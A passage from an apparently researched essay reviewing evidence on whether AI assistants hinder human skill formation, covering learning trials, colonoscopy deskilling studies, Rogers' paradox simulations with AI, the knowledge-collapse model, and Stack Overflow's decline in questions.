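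The 37 people who did not use the assistant solved 12 points more than the control group, although their experience was nearly the same. The assistant can hardly have taught them anything, so they were probably better or more motivated to begin with. This gap is about as large as the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, which shows how much such initial differences can matter. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants who requested help also did worse once it was gone, but they had chosen to request it, so they too may have differed from the start.

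To test whether hints are better, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, assigned nearly a thousand high-school students to three groups for practice sessions covering about 15 per cent of the mathematics curriculum in three grades. One group used a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a version of the same model, GPT-4, instructed to guide students without giving away the solution. The third had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

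| Score relative to students without AI | During practice | On the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot designed to tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The plain chatbot helped the students during practice but harmed their learning. The tutoring version removed nearly all the harm, which is much better evidence for hints than the comparison within Liu and colleagues' AI group. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of hints, because the researchers also gave the tutoring version solutions to the problems, which probably made it more accurate.

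The tutoring version did not raise exam scores either. Students who used it did more than twice as well as the others in practice, so a teacher who saw only their practice scores would have badly overestimated what they had learned. The material was part of their current course, and a school exam gives students more reason to try than a flat payment does. The 17 per cent difference is therefore more likely to reflect mathematics that students did not learn than a lack of effort, although the exam can't rule that out.

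### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found much the same among adults learning a professional skill. They gave 52 people who regularly program in Python two small tasks that required Trio, a library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete, correct code for both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

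The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the difference as 17 percentage points, and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the other group. With only 26 people in each group, the data fit anything from a small loss to a very large one. Nobody knew Trio at the start, so the lower score means that the AI group learned less.

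The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI about 25, which is not a reliable difference. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. Everyone with AI finished the second task, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The group without AI had therefore completed less, even though it learned more.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them themselves. Users of a shared assistant need this skill at finding errors to notice when the assistant has made a mistake.

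The researchers used screen recordings to sort 24 of the AI users into six patterns of use. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and they averaged about 33 per cent on the quiz. The other twelve asked it to explain things, with or without asking for code, and averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as people who had no AI. Two of these twelve let the assistant write everything and then questioned it about what it had written. They averaged 86 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the four people who only pasted the code in. These two groups are too small to support much of a conclusion, and again people had chosen their own approach. But the pattern fits the trial with high-school students, and it suggests that people can still learn after seeing the full answer if they go on to ask why it works. Readers in Lira and colleagues' study also learned from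 seeing a full answer, in their case a letter rewritten by an AI tool.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping their control group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of participants in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite explicit warnings. They changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other tools and refused decimal answers to discourage calculator use, but they don't report using screen recordings. If some of their participants cheated on the final problems, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one, depending on which group cheated more.

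### Experienced doctors after three months with AI

Only someone who has a skill can lose it, so studies of skill loss need experienced people rather than students or beginners. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, the doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

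The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex and the reason for the examination made little difference.

The study had no comparison group of doctors without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could also have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been busier. Doctors also find fewer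 adenomas when they spend less time inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, points out that the researchers had no record of this withdrawal time.

After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations they did with it, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In a pooled analysis of 20 earlier trials, such systems raised the detection rate by about eight points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. A simpler explanation is that something about the patients or the workload lowered detection rates both with and without AI. If so, AI still added about three points and the doctors had not become less skilled. The data can't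 show which explanation is right.

The drop was also very uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, which could be chance. The centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, as would be expected if their earlier lead was partly luck. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were about as common in the records after the change as before (0.063 and 0.062 per examination), but they are too rare for this to be very reassuring.

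Even if AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had been practising for 28 years on average and still worked without AI on many days, so it seems unlikely that they forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and less focused without it. That is closer to being less willing to try than to losing ability, and colonoscope withdrawal times would have been one way to check.

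A longer study found that doctors' detection without AI did not get worse after an AI system was introduced. According to a 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, with and without AI, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. The team included people who had developed the AI system, and the study did not include beginners. It was observational, like the Polish study, but its three-year span makes it a much better test of disuse than the Polish study's three months.

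### AI tutors in schools and universities

Trials of AI systems built or set up for teaching have mostly found gains, though their size varies widely. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. The study randomly chose which grades would use the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The tutor gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers. Pupils in those grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year than pupils in the usual remedial classes, or about 0.14 more if they took part for a full year.

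Other research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found about the same gain per hour of practice, so Khanmigo may have added little. Half of the pupils messaged it on no more than a third of the days they practised, and the typical pupil used it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore better evidence of how pupils use an optional tutor than of what a tutor can teach. Low use limited how much Khanmigo could teach pupils or replace their own practice, whereas Liu and colleagues had encouraged people to use the assistant.

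Earlier trials that Oreopoulos and Low review found larger gains. Henkel and colleagues (2024) evaluated Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils message through WhatsApp, in eleven Ghanaian schools. Two sessions a week in school raised pupils' growth scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class and one from an AI tutor made for the course. Students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, but the test came immediately after the lesson, so it doesn't show how much they remembered later.

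Two more studies had results favourable to AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science, technology, engineering and mathematics classes, with each instructor designing an AI tool to suit the class. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. The AI tutors planned the lesson, taught it by text and wrote the practice problems.

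These results look better for AI than those of the fraction experiments, probably in part because of what the comparison groups were doing. The *StudentBench* controls watched videos that had nothing to do with the GRE, so any useful teaching would have put the tutored students ahead. In the fraction experiments, the controls spent the same time solving fractions themselves, which is much harder to beat. Pupils will probably gain if an AI tutor gives them explanations or exercises they wouldn't otherwise have had, and lose if it does exercises they would have done themselves. But the Harvard students learned more from the tutor than from a well-designed class, so the choice of comparison group doesn't explain everything.

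### Which of the three effects each study can detect

| Study | Skill never learned | Skill lost through disuse | Less willingness to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, as missed practice | No, the sessions lasted about 15 minutes | Partly, through skipping |
| Bastani and colleagues | Yes | No, students were still learning the material | Not separately |
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes, Trio was new to everyone | No | Not separately |
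| Budzyń and colleagues | No, all the doctors were experienced | Only if nothing else changed | Not separately |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Yes, for the website and tutor combined | No | Only as reluctance to use the tutor |

The strongest evidence is that using an AI assistant can keep people from learning a skill in the first place. Randomised trials with schoolchildren and with programmers both found this, at least when people could get complete answers. There is decent evidence that people are less willing to try after the assistant is taken away, but it comes mostly from one team's experiments, in which trying harder earned people nothing. On whether people lose skills they already had, two observational studies of doctors had opposite results.

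A better test of lost skill would take people who are already competent, randomly give some of them an assistant for a year, and test everyone without it at intervals. To separate ability from effort, the researchers could pay for correct answers on half of the tests. If former users did badly only on the unpaid tests, they would still have the skill. A last test some months after the assistant was taken away would show whether a little practice brings the skill back.

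### What happens over months and years

Most of these experiments measured unaided performance within minutes of removing the AI. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use, but they cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework showed a lasting disadvantage.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news pictures and headlines were real or fake in three sessions, held at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session they worked first alone, then with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then alone again on new items. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But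 accuracy in the final, unassisted part of the session was 15.3 points lower in week four than at the start of the study. Nearly all of the drop was on fake items.

This drop may not reflect a growing loss of skill. Before people had talked to the chatbot that day, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in week four than in week zero, and that could be chance. If they had lost the skill, they should have done clearly worse at that point too. Rani and colleagues think short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the larger drop. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so we also don't know how people would have done after a month of judging the news without one. The study does show fairly well that three sessions of being corrected didn't make people better at spotting fakes.

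*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides the longest record, tracking 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for a pattern in users' practice records that may point to AI use. Ordinary users who showed more of this pattern improved more slowly, but there was no such relationship among users who had been on teams for the leading student contests. Among newer programmers who had reached the main university contest, where AI is forbidden, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern did better there.

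The researchers think that some people use AI to practise more effectively while others use it instead of practising, and that only the first kind of use helps in a contest without AI. This would fit the difference between hints and answers. But these programmers chose for themselves whether to use AI, and those who were losing interest may have both practised less and turned to AI more. Codeforces also doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, so some of the improvement it records may come from people using AI during contests.

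In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that it does not establish a persistent decline once people stop using AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, AI has repeatedly improved the work at hand while leaving later unaided ability unchanged or lower, and that the outcome depends a good deal on how the interaction is designed. It adds that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning across society. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. AI companies' usage records cover enormous numbers of people and show what they produce with the assistant, but contain almost nothing about what they could do without it.

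Waiting for better data could make that data harder to collect. A long experiment needs a control group that goes without AI, and Shen and Tamkin already found it hard to keep one from using it for an hour. If nearly everyone comes to rely on the same few assistants, a control group will be even harder to find.

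## Rogers' paradox: why cheap copying may leave a population no better off

The experiments described so far followed people for minutes, months or a few years. Researchers use mathematical models to study what happens when a whole population keeps copying for generations. In the best-known model, published in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying that takes little effort can spread until most of a population copies, and still leave the average member no better off than if nobody could copy. Researchers call this Rogers' paradox because it seems to conflict with the success humans have had by learning from one another.

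Rogers tested the common assumption that if natural selection gave us the capacity to learn from others, this capacity must make us better adapted on average. He imagined a species called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps learn directly from their environment, which takes effort and can be dangerous, as when a rat tries a new food that turns out to be poisonous. Others copy a random member of the previous generation. Snerdwumps inherit their way of learning, and whichever way works better becomes more common. The environment sometimes changes, and old information then loses its value.

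While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has just learned from the environment, so they get fresh information with almost no effort. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old. If everyone copied, nobody would notice when the environment changed. *Model 18*, a teaching page on the model, compares copiers to "scrounger" birds, which follow other birds to food and find none themselves.

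### The paradox in numbers

Suppose correct information is worth 1 and outdated information is worth 0. Learning always gives correct information but takes effort worth 0.3, so a learner ends up with 0.7. Copying takes no effort. The world changes with probability 0.1 in each period.

A copier is right if the world has stayed the same since the last period and the person they copied was right. Let p be the share of people who copy and q a copier's chance of being right. The people they can copy are learners (a share of 1 − p, all of them right) and other copiers (a share of p, right with probability q). So

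q = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + pq]

which gives

q = 0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

| Share who copy | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Average payoff | People who are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 97% |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 91% |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 78% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 53% |

People gain by switching to copying as long as its payoff is above 0.7. Setting q to 0.7 gives a p of about 0.74, so switching stops when about 74 per cent copy. The average payoff is then 0.7, the same as if nobody could copy. Only 78 per cent of people are right, and the lost accuracy exactly offsets what the population saves in learning costs.

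Copying raises the average at first, to a peak of about 0.76 when nearly half the population copies. At that point a copier still does better than a learner, so more learners switch to copying, and each switch makes the information a little older for everyone who copies.

When people stop switching between learning and copying, the average payoff always equals the learner's payoff. Anything that only makes copying more attractive therefore adds copiers without raising the average. If the world changed a tenth as often, about 98 per cent of people would copy and the average would still be 0.7. If learning reduced a person's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.3, the average would rise to 0.8. The paradox disappears if the world never changes, because copied information then stays correct.

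### Copying first and learning when it fails

Individuals in Rogers' model either copy or learn for themselves, never both. The standard answer to the paradox is to let them copy first, then learn for themselves if what they copied proves unsatisfactory (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007, *Critical social learning*).

If everyone in the worked example did this, everyone would be right at the end of every period. Copied information would fail only when the world had just changed, so people would lose the 0.3 in one period out of ten, and the average payoff would be 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97. Someone who went back to copying without checking would get only 0.90. Enquist and colleagues found that the strategy of checking copied information always beats pure copying and usually beats pure learning. It can fail to persist if copying is very inaccurate or reduces payoffs much more than learning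 does, or if the environment changes very often.

The 0.97 assumes that people notice every outdated answer without any loss of payoff. If they notice only a share d of the outdated answers, the average payoff is 0.97d / (0.1 + 0.9d). The average is 0.88 if they notice half, but 0.69 if they notice a fifth, which is slightly worse than having nobody to copy. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment with a rigged assistant, people rejected about a fifth of the wrong answers they looked at. With a bonus and feedback, they rejected about 42 per cent, which would give an average of 0.85 here. The comparison is rough, since an outdated answer may be easier or harder to spot than the tempting answer to a trick puzzle.

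It also matters whom people can copy. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. When individuals copied their neighbours and their offspring settled nearby, copying could spread even while it pushed average fitness below that of pure learners. In other conditions it raised the average. Copying first and learning alone only if that failed usually solved the problem, as did learning alone first and copying only if that failed. But in some conditions indiscriminate copiers outcompeted individuals using either strategy.

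### An AI that learns from everyone

In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI system to the model. They simulated 1,000 people in a world that changes with a probability of 0.01 at each step. Learning for oneself succeeds 66 per cent of the time, which the researchers reduce to about 63 per cent as a penalty for learning this way. People whose behaviour suits the current world survive each step with a probability of 0.93, and the rest with 0.85. Newcomers replace those who die and inherit a way of learning from the survivors.

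The AI is free to use and has no knowledge of its own. At each step, its accuracy is set to the population's average, so if 60 per cent of people are right, it gives the right answer with probability 0.6.

When people could only learn for themselves, the share whose behaviour suited the world settled at 0.58. With the AI, it settled at 0.58 again. Making other people harder or less reliable to copy, which makes the AI relatively more attractive, did not change this result. As in the worked example, people move to a better source until it is no better than learning alone.

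Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies, including withholding the AI whenever people could expect to do better by learning for themselves. People relied on it much less, but the average did not improve. This is probably because an AI that mirrors the population is right about as often as the people in it, so it adds little even when it is worth using.

The average did rise when people could try the AI's answer, see whether it worked and learn for themselves if it didn't. Suppose the AI gives 60 per cent of people the right answer. About 63 per cent of the rest then find it themselves, bringing the total to 85 per cent. The AI then learns from this better-informed population, so its next answers improve too. The benefit was smaller when the world changed very quickly. People can replace a wrong answer if they check it, but if they only judge the AI beforehand, they learn just how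 good it is on average.

The researchers also tested updating the AI less often, which did little harm up to a point. Beyond that, its answers became outdated, especially in a fast-changing world. Letting the AI learn directly from the world helped a great deal if this learning took few resources and usually succeeded. If the AI often reached wrong conclusions, the population did worse unless people checked its answers.

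This last variation matters because today's assistants do more than repeat what people have written. They can run code, search the web and test their own results. To the extent that they discover correct things this way, Rogers's argument doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that all new information comes from people who put in the effort to learn it themselves.

### When using the AI weakens people's own learning

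The simulations described so far assume that relying on the AI doesn't make people worse at learning on their own. Collins and colleagues also simulated a harsher case, in which each use of the AI cuts a person's chance of success at learning alone by a tenth. After seven uses, that chance is less than half of what it was.

People in this simulation still checked the AI's answers, but they were less able to replace the wrong ones, and the AI then learned from a weaker population. The average settled below the level reached when people checked answers and their ability to replace wrong ones was undamaged. When people could also copy other people, which carried a larger penalty but did no damage, the population gradually switched to that and stayed at a high level. Phasing out the AI after a while returned a population to the high level.

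The researchers chose the figure of a tenth per use without estimating it from data. The two studies of doctors who worked with AI had opposite results, so they don't support any particular figure. Nothing in the formula restores lost ability, so the recovery presumably comes from newcomers who have not yet used the AI. The simulated population turns away from the AI because people who avoid it survive more often, whereas real people would have to notice that they were getting worse.

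### Three AI systems instead of one

*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation to three AI systems. One learned from the people who had copied in the previous step, another from those who had learned for themselves, and the third from everyone. When people chose their source at random, the population settled at 0.578, almost the same as if everyone had learned alone. It reached 0.926 when a central program picked the most suitable source for each person at each step.

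The extra systems did not help by themselves because all three drew only on what the same 1,000 people already knew, and choosing among them at random gives people only the systems' average quality.

Bhatt and colleagues measure the possible gain from choosing assistants well by dividing the accuracy of the best possible choices by the accuracy of random ones. If three assistants are each right on 60 per cent of the questions in every subject, the ratio is 1 and it doesn't matter which one people ask. If instead there are two assistants, one right on 90 per cent of medical questions and 30 per cent of legal ones, and the other the reverse, the choice matters. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, random choices are right 60 per cent of the time and the best choices 90 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. People gain only if the assistants differ and people know, or are told, which one to ask.

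The model's assumptions made a result as high as 0.926 easier to reach. The program tracked the expected performance of every source, and people had to use whichever one it picked. The world had only a 0.0001 probability of changing at each step, so it would never change in about two thirds of 4,000-step runs. Once a few people are right in such a stable world, the program can direct everyone else to them with little risk that the answer will become outdated.

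The baseline is also unclear. The main text says that people in the baseline could learn alone, copy another person or use a random AI, while the appendix says they could only learn alone. If the appendix is correct, it is unsurprising that they did as well as individual learners, and the improvement to 0.926 may come partly from being able to copy at all.

The same team tested whether real people choose well between helpers, using multiple-choice mathematics questions. People working alone got 59 per cent right, and people who could hand questions to an AI or a human helper got 58 per cent. Those who were also given suggestions about whom to ask got 61 per cent, and those who, in addition, had to hand over the next question on a topic after making a mistake got 65 per cent. Each group had only 20 people, so even the largest of these differences could be due to chance.

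### When one person's choice affects another's work

In Rogers's model, learners get the same payoff whatever anyone else does, so copying can't leave them worse off. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes a model in which copying can do harm. People work in pairs and share the benefit of what they produce. Each can do their part, have an AI do it, or do nothing. Using the AI takes less effort, but its work gets worse as more people use it, because developers train later models on its output.

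With one set of the researchers' values, a person who does their own work loses 2, and the work is worth 2.25 to them and 2.25 to their partner. If everyone does their own work, each person gets 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. A person who uses the AI loses only 1.5, so people switch to it until its work is bad enough to cancel that advantage. This happens when half of them use it and its work is worth 1.75 to the user and 1.75 to their partner. People who still do their own work now receive 2 from the average partner instead of 2.25, and everyone's payoff has fallen from 2.5 to 2.25.

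Baumann and colleagues prove that this loss always occurs if people would have done the task even if AI didn't exist and if both human and AI work continue in the long run. But their proof assumes that AI work is never better than human work and gets worse with use. So far, new models have kept improving even as AI-written text has spread.

Rogers's model also leaves no room for progress, since information is either right or outdated. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models skills that build up over generations. People copy the most skilled person they can find, usually fall short of that person's skill, and occasionally exceed it. The paper assumes that letting AI produce the work halves both the average shortfall and the variation in results, while using AI only for advice reduces the shortfall by 20 per cent and the variation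 by 5 per cent.

Populations that let AI do the work did better at first, but those that used it for advice overtook them after 18 generations. Progress depended on the few people who surpassed whoever they copied, and populations with less variation had fewer such people. Within a mixed population, however, individuals did better by letting AI do the work, so the practice spread. These percentages are also assumptions, and 18 generations of learning are not necessarily 18 human lifetimes.

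### How far to trust such simple models

Rogers called his model far too simple to be a realistic description of human culture. He used an imaginary species as a counterexample to the claim that a capacity for culture must be beneficial if natural selection produced it. He also listed features he had left out that might make copying beneficial. People may copy those who are successful, prefer behaviour that works, improve on what they copy, or decide whether to copy based on how good the available information is. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* uses the paradox as an example of the limitations of oversimplified models.

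The prediction of "no better off" also assumes that people stop switching to copying once it no longer gives them an advantage. If they trust a source too much, they may keep switching past that point, and in the worked example the average falls to 0.50 when 90 per cent copy. Or they may switch slowly and enjoy the higher average for a long time before the gain disappears.

The models measure only how many people are right and how much effort that takes, so they leave out other possible losses, such as shared knowledge shrinking when people put in less effort. Copiers in the models also get only an answer, whereas some copiers in the lock-box experiment learned the rule too.

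## The knowledge-collapse model: good personal advice and shrinking shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe how accurate advice could do lasting harm. People who get good answers about their own problems stop working those problems out themselves, so they stop producing findings that others could have used. This can eventually leave everybody worse off, whereas copying in Rogers's model leaves the average person no better off.

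### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how diseases work and which drugs treat them, and knowledge of her particular patient. The model assumes that knowing the patient is worthless without the general knowledge. A doctor who records every symptom but misunderstands the disease can't treat it.

She learns about both at once. When she works through a difficult case, she finds out what is wrong with this patient and may also notice something that would help other doctors. Similarly, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working program, and a public note about the bug mostly helps other people. One person's contribution to general knowledge is tiny, so in the model people ignore it when they decide how hard to work.

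In the main version of the model, AI advice concerns only a person's own situation. For example, an assistant reads a patient's record and suggests what is wrong, but it doesn't discover new diseases or treatments. The researchers relax this assumption later.

### How much effort people make

The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of a person's errors, so higher precision means smaller errors. X is the precision of general knowledge, which everyone in a community shares, and Y is the precision of a person's knowledge of their own situation. A judgement counts as correct if it is off by less than one unit. With precision X, the chance of that is

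G(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A precision of 1 gives a 68 per cent chance of being right, and a precision of 4 gives 95 per cent.

What a person knows about their own situation comes from three sources:

Y = s + ke + τ

Here s is what they know at the start, e is their effort, k is how much they learn per unit of effort, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Effort costs e^α/α, where α is a number above 1 that determines how steeply the cost rises. People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

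b × k × G(X) × g(Y) = e^(α − 1)

The left side is the gain from slightly more effort, and the right side is the added burden. On the left, b is the extra value of understanding one's own situation when one's general knowledge is also correct. g(Y) = φ(√Y)/√Y, where φ is the height of the bell curve, is how much slightly more precision raises the chance of being right.

General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile because G(X) multiplies the gain. AI advice reduces that gain by raising Y, since people who are already nearly sure benefit little from more certainty.

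Suppose α is 2, X is 4, and b, k and s are all 1. Without AI, τ is 0 and the condition gives an effort of about 0.19. The chance of judging one's own situation correctly is about 0.73. If an assistant raises τ to 3, effort falls to about 0.025, but the chance of judging correctly rises to 0.96. Someone who made no effort would still have a chance of 0.95, so there is little reason to make an effort.

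### What the next generation inherits

Each period, a new group of people inherits the general knowledge that earlier groups built up. Some of it goes out of date as new diseases appear and software changes. The model's law of motion is

1/X′ = 1/(X + cNe) + v

where X′ is the precision of general knowledge in the next period, N is the number of people who pool their findings, c is what each unit of effort adds, and v is how much the world changes in one period. People's findings raise the precision from X to X + cNe, and the changing world then lowers it.

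To continue the example, let cN be 5.2 and v be 0.05. Without AI, people's findings raise X from 4 to 5, and change brings it back to 4, so general knowledge stays level. With τ at 3, their findings raise X only to 4.13, and change brings it down to 3.42 in the next period. It keeps falling until it levels off at about 1.4.

| Accuracy of advice (τ) | Effort | General knowledge (X) | Right on general matters | Right on own situation | Right on both |
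|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 4.0 | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 0.061 | 2.4 | 88% | 89% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.020 | 1.4 | 76% | 96% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.7 | 60% | 99% | 59% |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 37% | over 99% | 37% |

(Long-run values that follow from the equations with these invented numbers.)

When the assistant with a τ of 3 first arrives, the share of people who get both judgements right rises from 69 to 91 per cent. It falls to about 78 per cent after ten periods and 73 per cent in the long run. That is still better than having no AI, so a loss of general knowledge doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. With a τ of 8, people are clearly worse off than with no AI. The best τ in this example is about 1.5. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that, under a mild condition on how much people know at the start, making advice more accurate beyond some level lowers long-run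 welfare.

Each person in the model is right to work less, given how good the advice is. Everyone would gain if everyone worked harder, but one person's extra work would make no noticeable difference to X.

In the model, the advice never gets worse. It becomes less useful because people lose the general knowledge that makes it valuable. In their critical appraisal, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) say the model predicts that AI advice will get worse where shared knowledge has shrunk. That worry is reasonable because developers train AI on what people write, but the original equations hold the quality of advice (τ) fixed, so continued improvement in AI advice would not refute them.

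### When shared knowledge disappears altogether

In the example, general knowledge shrinks but never vanishes, however accurate the advice is. Total collapse is locally stable only when α − 1 is below 1/4. In that case, a community with almost no general knowledge loses what remains.

This is because two quantities shrink at different rates as X approaches zero. The effort needed to keep X steady is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). When α is 2, that power is one half, so at an X of 0.01 the needed effort is 0.0001 and the chosen effort is 0.1, ignoring constant factors. People do far more than enough, and knowledge recovers. When α is 1.2, the power is 2.5, so the chosen effort is only 0.00001, which is less than needed, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

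A low α means people respond strongly to incentives. When α is 2, a 10 per cent fall in the gain from effort cuts effort by 10 per cent. At the borderline value of 1.25, the same fall cuts effort by 34 per cent, and at lower values by more.

Communities on the wrong side of the border keep most of their general knowledge only if they start with enough of it. Below that tipping point, they eventually lose it all. More accurate advice raises the tipping point, and past a critical accuracy every community loses all its general knowledge. A small improvement in the advice can therefore turn a modest long-run loss into a total one.

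Kallel and El Louadi complain that social media posts reduced the model to the claim that AI is mathematically certain to destroy human knowledge. The paper proves only that collapse follows from certain assumptions, and it doesn't assess whether any real community meets them.

### Pooling findings and supplying advice

In the model, greater connectivity raises both X and effort if it lets more people pool their general findings (a larger N), but lowers both if it gives people accurate advice about their own situations. In the example with τ at 3, doubling the size of the community raises X from 1.4 to about 2.05, effort from 0.020 to 0.023, and the share of people who get both judgements right from 73 to 81 per cent.

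This distinction helps explain the lock-box experiment. The solutions players saw from their partners opened the box they were working on, so in the model's terms these solutions resembled personal advice. Players who received them needed more examples to work out the rule. A partner's idea about how the keys related to the colours would have been closer to pooled general knowledge.

Pooling always helps in this model partly because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone makes their own observations and that the community combines them perfectly. The model leaves out a drawback of being well connected that appeared in the route-planning experiment, where people who constantly saw one another's work ended up with routes that were too alike.

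Offsetting better advice through pooling also requires a much larger community. In the example, holding X at 4 would require a community about seven and a half times as large when τ is 3, and about 136 times as large when τ is 8. The researchers prove that, for very large communities, the accuracy of advice at which shared knowledge collapses grows only with the logarithm of community size.

The model does not vary the number of AI systems. Everyone gets equally accurate advice, whether it comes from one assistant or fifty. The damage comes from people doing less, even when the advice is right, and not from shared mistakes. A companion model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, does compare one AI system with several.

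### Worse advice, no advice or better pooling

Because too much accuracy causes the harm, the paper considers having a regulator require random noise in the AI's recommendations, to cap τ at the level that is best in the long run. If general knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point, the cap alone isn't enough. The regulator would first suspend AI advice so that people have to learn for themselves again, then allow it back under the cap once knowledge has recovered.

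This two-stage policy is optimal when judged only by the long-run average. Diagnoses made during a moratorium of any finite length don't affect that average, however many patients get worse ones. A government would have to weigh those patients against later ones, and the proof doesn't show how.

Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that anyone could enforce a cap. No developer wants to make its product worse, accuracy has too many dimensions to regulate with one number, and countries that lead in AI have little interest in holding it back. They think limits within particular professions are more realistic, since some already have rules about the advice their members give.

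Better pooling of what people learn requires no such sacrifice. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, mentions public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as ways to do this. Kallel and El Louadi also prefer this remedy. But it works only if people use those places, and very few people still use one of the best known.

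### What happened on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask questions in public and other programmers answer them. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
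| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

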